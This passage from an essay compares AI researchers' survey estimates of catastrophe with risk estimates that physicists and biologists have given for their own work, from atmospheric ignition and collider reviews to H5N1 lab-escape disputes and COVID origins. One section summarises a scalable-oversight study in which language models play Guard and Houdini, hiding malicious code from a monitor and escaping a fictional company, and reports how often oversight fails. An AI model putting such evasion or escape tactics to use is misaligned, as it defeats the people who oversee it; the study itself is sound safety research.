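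ESPAI's data show the same pattern. AI Impacts also asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought so about the manipulation of public opinion. For two scenarios involving powerful AI with badly set goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. In the same survey, half the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, so the contrast with the London result can't be due only to different samples.

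In 2023, 55% of researchers also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone who holds that view is unlikely to name extinction as a main worry unprompted, even if they answer 5% when asked for a probability.

It is still puzzling that the typical AI researcher sees a 10% chance of permanent ruin, yet almost nobody in the field calls it their chief concern. If the outcome were literal extinction, a 10% chance would amount to more than 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, far more than anyone expects from deepfakes. A person who weighed harms by size as well as likelihood would put extinction first. Perhaps researchers discount it because it seems distant, or because they feel they can do more about nearer problems. In 2023, 54% of ESPAI respondents thought that the difficulty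 of getting advanced AI to do what people want, and not just what they ask for, was at least a "very important problem", but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Many researchers may also hold their 5% or 10% only loosely, giving it in a survey but not using it when they decide what to worry about.

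## What chances of catastrophe have physicists given for their own work?

Physicists have more than once calculated whether one of their experiments could destroy the world, and concluded that it couldn't, or that the chance was minute. Physicists who worried about what governments would do with nuclear weapons gave far gloomier forecasts, some gloomier than anything in the AI surveys.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

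In July 1942 a small group of theorists met at Berkeley to discuss how nuclear weapons might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, formally began the next month, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026).

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what happened. The group hoped to use the heat of an atomic bomb to set off deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. Teller asked whether the same heat might set off the air. Nitrogen nuclei can also release energy by reacting with each other, and if the reaction heated the neighbouring air enough, it might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory,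 took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. In a recording on Web of Stories, Teller recalls that Compton treated the problem as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate place to work.

Bethe did a first calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". At Los Alamos, Konopinski did a more thorough one with Teller's encouragement. The surviving version, report LA-602 by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It probably reflects what the physicists knew before the first test, but historians can't be sure how closely.

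LA-602 bases its argument on an energy balance. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. Reactions between nitrogen nuclei supply the energy, and most of the loss is radiation that electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. This radiation escapes without warming anything nearby because air is so transparent to it. The ignition temperature, if there were one, would be the temperature at which the gain caught up with the loss.

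Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react when they are that hot, so the three physicists made worst-case assumptions: that nuclei reacted whenever they touched, that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (the yield of an especially energetic type), and that all this energy stayed where it was produced. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

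The margin was not always wide. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, which the report calls disquieting. Only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. In so large a volume, moreover, light would collide with the hot electrons before getting out and carry off still more of their energy. (Physicists call this Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton.)

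A ratio of 1.6 is a safety margin, not a probability. To derive a probability from it, the physicists would have had to estimate the chance that their worst-case assumptions were too optimistic, and they didn't try. They mentioned a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and concluded that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale.

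Later work supports their conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that no explosion could detonate the Earth's atmosphere or oceans. Detonating an ocean would take twenty times as much deuterium as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons, hundreds of thousands of times the yield of the largest one ever exploded.

Some of the people involved were calmer than others. Before the first test, codenamed Trinity, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that he never thought about the possibility that day, because he was worried that a part he had helped design might fail and leave the bomb a dud. James Conant, a senior administrator on the project, thought for a moment that the air had ignited because the flash lasted longer than he expected. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that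 there was not "the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, and that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. He may have been exaggerating the earlier doubt to make the hydrogen bomb look safe.

### Three in a million

The number people usually attach to this story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if calculations had shown more than about a three-in-a-million chance of vaporising the earth. She wrote that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage.

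Buck therefore reports both a limit, three in a million, and a result just under it. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, also treats three in a million as the limit. It would be an odd coincidence if a physical calculation had come out just under a limit that Compton had picked beforehand. Nobody has produced such a calculation, and LA-602 contains no probability.

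When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the number in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He later told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations.

Bethe knew the physics, but he wasn't present when Compton talked to Buck, so he is a less reliable witness to what was said. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, published three years before Buck's article, Compton recalls agreeing with Oppenheimer that the bombs must never be made unless the calculations showed reliably that they could not explode the air or the sea. This condition demanded proof and included no figure. Most likely, three in a million was at most a tolerance threshold that Compton mentioned to a writer fourteen years after the test, and "slightly less" is a misreport. The figure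 shouldn't be cited as a risk that physicists calculated.

The threshold would also have been fairly lax. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later.

Writers have since changed the number by accident. An addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) repeats that version. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and puts the figure at three in 100,000, ten times what Buck wrote.

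### A "Compton constant" for AI

Those last two mistakes occur in an attempt to apply the same kind of calculation to AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT and one of the paper's four authors, wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an extremely capable AI escapes human control. He puts it at 90%. The Guardian quotes him as saying that it isn't enough for companies to "feel good about it". He thinks that if several companies calculated the number and agreed, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

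Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games, each between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" trying to outwit it. In one, the Houdini hid malicious behaviour in a computer program and the Guard looked for it. In another, the Houdini played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. The researchers used the results to estimate how win rates change as the players become more capable. They then modelled a chain in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one, with oversight having to succeed at every step.

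The paper measured ability on a rating scale borrowed from chess, on which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games for each one it loses. With a 400-point gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the malicious-code game and 9.4% in the escape game. A judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time in the debating game, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. Failure rates in the other three games ranged from 86.5% to 90.6%, close to Tegmark's 90%.

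These are calculated estimates in a sense, but of the outcome of games. The paper describes the games as relatively simple and says that the method would estimate the real risk only if applied in more realistic settings. Konopinski's group had a big advantage. Electrons radiate the same way over New Mexico as in a laboratory, and where the physicists lacked a measurement, they could exaggerate the danger and still find that the air wouldn't burn. AI researchers don't know which assumptions about a future system would count as the worst case, or whether a language model acting out an escape in a game is easier or harder to stop than one that is really trying to escape.

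The constant also covers only one attempt at supervision. If each new generation of AI brought an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance that people had lost control would pass 50% with the seventh generation.

### What the collider reviews promised

Particle physicists faced the question again at the end of the 1990s. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York was about to start colliding heavy nuclei, and CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, was building the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three disasters that people feared. The collisions might shift empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and leave a universe unfit for life. They might create a clump of "strange matter" that would turn any ordinary matter it touched into more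 strange matter, until it had converted the whole planet. Or they might make a small black hole that would swallow the Earth.

The main reply was the cosmic-ray argument, which Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used in 1983. Fast particles from space constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many with far more energy than a collider can supply. CERN's safety reviewers estimated in 2008 that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth alone. If such collisions were catastrophic, the Moon and the visible stars should no longer exist.

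This argument has a gap, because a cosmic ray strikes a target at rest, so whatever it creates flies on at great speed and may pass straight through a planet. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave debris that is nearly still. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any dangerous clumps of strange matter from these collisions would eventually slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars and blow them up. Astronomers know roughly how many stars explode, and the three physicists used that count to calculate that the risk from RHIC was below two in a billion for each year of running.

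AI Impacts asked researchers for their best guess, whereas Dar's group gave the largest risk that the astronomical evidence still allowed. The true risk could be zero, and most physicists surely thought it was.

In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent argued that such limits were still much too weak to reassure anyone. The limit from Dar's group, two in a billion a year, comes to two in 100 million over ten years of running. With six billion people alive, that means up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in Brookhaven's own review allowed up to 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment if it could only guarantee that the expected number of deaths was no higher than 120. Kent compared the figures with official policy on radiation hazards and concluded that consistency required a limit of about one in a million billion per year, even ignoring future generations. The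 limit from Dar's group was about two million times higher.

The Brookhaven reviewers first presented the astronomical limits as reassuring in themselves. They later relied mainly on theory, saying that what physicists know about strange matter rules out the disaster whatever the limits are. That answers Kent only for people who trust the theory, and Ord and colleagues point out that models of strange matter disagree widely about its basic properties.

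In 2005 Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a different flaw in the safety argument. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so Earth's survival doesn't show that planets are rarely destroyed. They got around this by using Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before so many had been destroyed, but Earth formed rather late. They put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. This upper limit was lower than the previous one, but still a thousand times higher than Kent's standard. By then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of a flawed argument.

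Physicists mostly stopped giving numbers for the LHC. A CERN study in 2003 found no basis for any conceivable threat. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the collider would not endanger the Earth, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Theory strongly suggests that a tiny black hole evaporates at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If it neither evaporated nor stayed charged, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will exist anyway, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

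According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities of catastrophe below 10^-40, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. It is very hard to see how anybody could justify that much confidence in a human argument.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this doubt into a formula. The first of them is the Toby Ord whose remark about AI researchers is under test here. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that people care about also includes the case in which the argument is flawed, written ¬A:

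P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

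A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strange-matter argument of Dar's group has about thirty steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Physicists have also made mistakes when a great deal was at stake. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

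The last number in the example, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. Yet it almost entirely determines the answer, as these results show when everything else stays the same:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
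| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2,000 |

A flaw in a proof of safety isn't evidence of danger. It only means that readers should return to what they would have believed without the proof. If someone published a mistaken proof that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, pencils would be no more dangerous than before. Ord and colleagues accept this for pencils, because there is no plausible way that dropping one could destroy the world. A collider is different, since physicists had described ways in which it might. But all of those required several unproven ideas to be true together, and the Moon's survival is rough evidence of safety that doesn't depend on a thirty-step argument. Repairing the only flaw known to have mattered, as Tegmark and Bostrom did, revealed no extra danger. An estimate well below 1 in 1,000 seems reasonable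 for colliders, particularly after the three-part argument about black holes.

The formula still seriously undermines Mangano's 10^-40. To defend even one in a billion, someone who allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed would have to put the chance of disaster, if it was flawed, at about one in a million or less. Ord and colleagues didn't think anybody had justified such a number for the LHC. They calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They wanted a group that included more than physicists to do further analysis before the LHC started, but it started without that analysis.

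Even with this formula, the estimates for physics remain far below those for AI. If every flaw in a safety argument led to catastrophe, the total risk still could not be much higher than the chance of a flaw. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the risk is at most about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the 5% that the typical AI researcher gave for years. So the gap between collider physicists and AI researchers is real, but much smaller than it appears from the published numbers.

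### The physicists who expected a nuclear war

A collider review covers what one machine will do. Physicists were far more pessimistic when they considered what people would do with the bomb. Teller drew this distinction in an October 1945 letter to Fermi, writing that the danger of the hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour.

The best-known early forecast came in June 1945, before the first nuclear test. A committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck and including Leo Szilard, urged the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report predicted that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly, that other countries might need three or four years to overcome its lead, and that an arms race would follow unless governments agreed on international control. The committee was right about both the timing and the arms race, which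 followed the first Soviet test in August 1949, four years and two months after the report. It also warned that a surprise attack might one day devastate every major American city, but it gave no probability.

Many colleagues shared the fear. Time's *World War III Preview* describes *One World or None*, a 1946 collection by scientists and others, none of whom believed there was an effective defence against atomic bombs. Edward Condon, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, imagined saboteurs hiding bombs in American cities ahead of a third world war. These accounts describe what a war would be like but, again, give no odds.

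Szilard came closer to giving odds. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade Roosevelt to look into the bomb, so he was clearly a practitioner. In a lecture he gave at American universities from November 1961, he said he believed the country was heading for all-out war and that the chances of getting through the next ten years without one were "slim". He acted on this belief during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when he flew to Geneva and introduced himself at CERN as the first refugee from America.

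C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist at Cambridge, knew the bomb's makers from recruiting scientists for the British government during the war, but he hadn't helped build it. In December 1960 he went further, telling the American Association for the Advancement of Science it was a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most. His prediction assumed that there would be no agreement to restrict nuclear arms, and that the race would speed up and more countries would join, a condition that people who quote him usually leave out. In that case, he said, China and several other states would have the bomb within six years.

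China tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1963 banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, so Snow's condition was only partly met. The arms race continued despite the treaty, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Szilard's forecast had no such condition, and it looks bad. Suppose "slim" meant a 10% chance of ten years without war, and compare him with somebody who thought that chance was 90%. The peace that followed was nine times as likely on the second view as on the first. That is strong evidence against Szilard's forecast but doesn't refute it, because things with a 10% chance do happen. He was also trying to prevent the war he forecast. In the same lecture he proposed a political movement against the arms race, which he founded in 1962. If warnings like his made war even slightly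 less likely, his judgment of the danger was better than the outcome suggests.

These forecasts show that Ord's remark needs correcting. At least one leading nuclear physicist thought that the weapons his field had produced would probably lead to all-out war within a decade. Nobody surveyed nuclear physicists in 1961, so we don't know how typical he was.

The threshold differs too. Snow's prediction would have come true if one bomb had destroyed one city. Szilard meant something much worse, but even an all-out war might not meet ESPAI's threshold, and neither man left an estimate of the chance that such a war would end humanity. Suppose a physicist in 1961 put the chance of all-out war at 90%. If he put the chance that such a war would end humanity at 1%, his estimate by the ESPAI standard would be 0.9%, well below that of the typical AI researcher. If he put that chance at 10%, his estimate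 would be 9%, about the same as the latest AI figure.

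## What chances of catastrophe have biologists given for their own work?

In 2007, two American scientific bodies asked biologists how likely it was that research in the life sciences would help somebody carry out a biological attack within five years. The median answer was 10%, the same number that AI researchers most recently gave for human extinction or disempowerment. The biologists were judging a much smaller disaster, so the match is a coincidence. But their answers suggest that scientists outside AI sometimes see a substantial chance of harm from their own field.

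### Ten thousand invitations

The National Research Council, which belongs to the US National Academies, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) organised the survey. AAAS e-mailed 10,000 of its members in the life sciences. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2009), 1,570 of them completed the questionnaire and another 384 answered part of it. The completion rate was about 16%, compared with ESPAI's response rate of 15% in 2023. About 95% had conducted or managed research, so nearly all were practitioners in the same broad sense as ESPAI's respondents.

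"Dual-use" research is work that scientists intend to be beneficial but others could misuse. In the National Academies' *Final Questionnaire*, respondents typed in the percentage chance that "knowledge, tools, or techniques from dual use life sciences research" would "facilitate an act of bioterrorism" in the next five years. Just before that, they gave the chance of an act of bioterrorism anywhere in the world and the chance of one in the United States.

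The mean answers were 51% for an attack anywhere, 35% for one in the United States, and 28% for an attack that dual-use research had helped. Answers to each question ranged from 0% to 100%. On the research question, the most common answers were 5%, 10% and 50%, in that order, and the median was 10%. As in ESPAI, some very high answers pull the mean well above the median.

The National Academies found that scientists who did the riskier kinds of work rated the danger about the same, on average, as other scientists did. The mean estimate for every group, including people who called their own research dual-use, was within three percentage points of 28%.

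This is probably the closest equivalent to ESPAI in another field, though mainly in method. The biggest difference is the size of the harm. The organisers set no minimum number of victims, so even a minor attack would count, such as the one in 1984 when a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella, making about 750 people ill but killing no one. Respondents also considered only deliberate misuse within five years, whereas the general ESPAI question has no end date and includes accidents.

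Nobody asked the biologists how likely an attack would be to become a catastrophe, so their answers can't be converted into an ESPAI-style estimate without assuming that number. Suppose a biologist gives a 10% chance of a research-assisted attack every five years and thinks one such attack in 1,000 would kill millions. Her estimate for that outcome over a century would be about 0.2%, or about 2% if she thinks it's one attack in 100. Her estimate for extinction would be lower still.

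The sample is also weaker than ESPAI's. AAAS could email only the members who had given it an address, a little over a third of those in the life sciences. It announced the topic in advance, while AI Impacts said only that its 2023 survey was about the future of AI progress. A quarter of the biologists said they had worked with pathogens or toxins on the government's controlled list, but the National Academies estimated that fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally do so at the time. Some of the gap comes from people who had done such work before the rules existed, or who didn't know what was on the list, but people with a stake in the subject may also have been more likely to reply. The committee behind the report declined to generalise from the respondents even to other AAAS members.

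Most estimates of the chance of extinction from biology come from risk specialists rather than biologists. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. Participants gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause human extinction. Toby Ord later put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 3% over the next hundred years. Even these specialists gave lower chances of extinction or existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics than the typical AI researcher gives for AI.

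### Once in 33 billion years

Biologists have disagreed far more widely about laboratory accidents. The best example is a dispute over H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections but spread poorly from person to person. Two laboratories made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, hoping to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic. Scientists often use ferrets in place of people to study influenza. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, led one of the teams.

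In early 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. By May 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch was arguing that the experiments posed substantial risks to human life, in a paper with Galvani called *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. He and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby then published an estimate of those risks.

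They multiplied the chance that somebody in a laboratory catches the virus in a given year by the chance that the infection then spreads widely:

P(pandemic) = P(infection) × P(spread, given infection)

They estimated the yearly chance of a laboratory infection from American records for 2004 to 2010, which listed four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the level relevant to this research. They divided four by 2,044 laboratory-years, a total that also includes laboratories at other safety levels, and got about 0.2%. They put the chance that an infection would start a pandemic at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory operates. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a roughly 1% to 11% chance of starting one. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports that they expected such a pandemic to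 kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the same formula and the same records. He calculated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to somebody else "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". This table shows how he got there, with his figures for individuals converted to a laboratory with ten workers:

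| Step | Critics | Fouchier | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year in the records | 1 in 500 | below 1 in 7,000 | 14 times |
| Extra safety measures | no adjustment | divide by 10 | 10 times |
| Vaccinated workers | no adjustment | multiply by 0.35 | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | no adjustment | multiply by 0.2 | 5 times |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5–60% | 5–60% | none |
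| Infected workers shed less virus | no adjustment | divide by 100 | 100 times |
| Quarantine | no adjustment | divide by 100 | 100 times |
| Virus spreads less well in people | no adjustment | divide by 2 | 2 times |

Together these steps make Fouchier's estimate about 40 million times lower than his critics'. He puts the chance of infection about 2,000 times lower than they do, and the chance of spread about 20,000 times lower.

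The two sides also disagreed about which infections to count. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so Fouchier put the rate for viruses at less than one in 70,000 per year for each person with laboratory access. He took some later factors from medical studies, such as the 65% efficacy of influenza vaccines. He assumed a tenfold reduction for extra safety measures and wrote that nobody knew its true size. For quarantine he used a hundredfold reduction, supposing that an exposed worker would meet at most one person instead of about a hundred.

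### What the critics replied

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, challenged nearly every step. They pointed out that the infection rate isn't necessarily zero or tiny just because no infections were recorded. By a common statistical rule, if something hasn't happened in n trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is about 0.15%, not much below their own estimate of 0.2%. They added that laboratories elsewhere had recorded accidental viral infections, and that many infections go unreported.

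Counting people with access also makes the work look safer than it is, because some of them rarely enter the laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred a figure from an American research institute, where staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about a 1% chance of infection for every 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time working year.

They called the tenfold reduction arbitrary, though they agreed that a risk assessment should give some credit for extra safety measures. They argued that the reductions for vaccines and drugs partly count the same protection twice. Many workers in the original records had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% infection rate already reflects that protection. They thought a vaccinated and treated worker would probably pass on five to eight times less virus, and only if somebody noticed the infection quickly and the medicines worked.

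Their most damaging objection is that several of Fouchier's safeguards can fail together. He multiplied the risk reductions as if the safeguards worked independently, but quarantine and prompt treatment both depend on someone noticing the exposure. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless, so that laboratory's precautions couldn't protect people in the next one.

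A small number of such cases can account for most of the risk. Suppose that none of the precautions against spread apply to one infection in 100, so its chance of spreading is the original 5% to 60%. Those cases alone would make the overall chance of spread at least 0.05% to 0.6%, about 200 times Fouchier's figure. Stricter quarantine wouldn't help, because the remaining risk comes from infections that never lead to quarantine. Ord and colleagues raised a similar objection to the collider reports.

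The last dispute was over how dangerous the virus was. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that he had earlier described it as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". They added that if he was right, the research would also be less useful. If only a quarter of such experiments produced viruses dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but three out of four warnings based on the results would be false alarms.

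### Between the two estimates

Fouchier had some good arguments. A rate for laboratories in general is probably too high for a laboratory with unusually strict precautions. He also reported that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. Natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, which is a chance of roughly 3% a year. Even at the critics' highest figure, then, a natural pandemic is about 30 times as likely as one from a single laboratory.

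But Fouchier's result was much too confident. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) used intermediate figures of a 10% chance that an escaped infection would cause a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did. Combined with Fouchier's own one-in-a-million chance of an infection, these give 14 expected deaths for each year of work. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, objected that Klotz hadn't justified how the numbers should reflect the precautions at Fouchier's laboratory. Klotz later complained, in a public comment included in *Combined Public Comments May 2015*, that Fouchier had never addressed the calculation of deaths.

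After the American government stopped funding some of this research in 2014, the National Institutes of Health hired an independent consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*). *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises Gryphon's result as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in this type of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic.

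Gryphon's estimate is for a whole country, while the other two are for one laboratory. If the United States had ten such laboratories, the critics' method would give about 0.1% to 1% a year, which is higher than Gryphon's range. But even the bottom of Gryphon's range would be more than 60,000 times the top of Fouchier's range scaled up to ten laboratories.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's figures to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies them by four on the assumption that three-quarters of the research happens in other countries. This gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such pandemic in a century would be between 1.6% and 55%. This range is wide enough to support either side in the dispute. It also includes the 5% and 10% that AI researchers have given, although their figures are for the end of humanity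 rather than a pandemic.

### Did research cause COVID-19?

Scientists' estimates of the chance that their own field will cause a catastrophe usually concern the future, but COVID-19 has led biologists to estimate the chance that theirs already has. The pandemic killed at least seven million people, and scientists still disagree about whether the virus first reached people from animals or through a research-related accident.

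*The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey of 168 experts from 47 countries, out of 1,138 invited. The sample included 78 epidemiologists and 74 virologists, and most of the others worked in biosafety, biosecurity or evolutionary genetics. On average, they put the chance that the pandemic had a natural origin at 77% and the chance that it came from a research-related accident at 21%.

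The typical expert was more confident than those means suggest. The median probability for a natural origin was 90%, which leaves at most about 10% for an accident. A minority with very different opinions again moved the mean. Both the mean and the median are close to those from ESPAI's 2024 round.

On average, virologists gave an 82% probability that COVID-19 had a natural origin and epidemiologists gave 72%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epidemiologists were more likely than virologists to think that major gaps remained in what scientists know about the origin. For the next pandemic, 96% of virologists and 85% of epidemiologists chose a natural origin as the most likely, and 8% of the whole sample chose a research-related accident.

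Virologists are closer to being practitioners here, since some of them do the kind of research that might have gone wrong. They could be less suspicious because they know the evidence and the laboratories better, or because the accusation is against their own profession. Ackerman and colleagues' data can't show which of these is right, though experts who knew more of the earlier studies gave similar answers to those who knew fewer.

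Medical Brief reports that some people on social media called the survey important and others called it a "fake study". The researchers excluded countries that the organisation Freedom House rates as "not free", to protect respondents from pressure, so nobody in China could take part. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a summary for the public, overstates one result by saying that about a fifth of the experts thought an accident was the more likely origin. The full report says a fifth gave a non-natural origin at least a 50% chance, which includes anybody who thought the chances were even.

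These answers still matter for Ord's comparison, because many of the experts thought there was a real chance that research had already caused millions of deaths. They weren't all judging their own type of research, and their answers aren't forecasts, since they were explaining a particular event with evidence to examine. But someone who sees even a 10% chance that research started COVID-19 can hardly regard research-related pandemics in general as a negligible danger.

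### A pause without a probability

Some biologists have acted on fears about their own work without estimating how likely the harm was. In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Several of them had helped to develop the technique. They worried that altered bacteria might spread disease, and asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

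About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should happen next. They agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, but that scientists should keep postponing the most hazardous experiments. In their statement, the organisers ranked risks in words, from minimal to high.

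The National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed rules in 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria of which no more than one in 100 million could keep the new DNA alive outside the laboratory. That figure was a design requirement, and nobody had calculated the chance of an epidemic from it.

The Institutes began to relax the rules within a few years, as tests and experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than the letter's signatories had feared. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA work needed little special oversight. James Watson later regretted signing the letter.

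The later relaxation doesn't prove that the pause was a mistake. The signatories had said they didn't know how large the risk was, and a short delay can be sensible when the possible harm is great, even if it is unlikely. A stated probability is also a poor guide to how seriously scientists take a danger. Berg and his colleagues postponed experiments without giving a figure, whereas ESPAI's respondents gave high figures and mostly didn't want AI to slow down.

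### Mirror life

In December 2024 another group of biologists warned about mirror bacteria, which they might have helped to create. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists yet, but scientists have made some of the molecules it would need.

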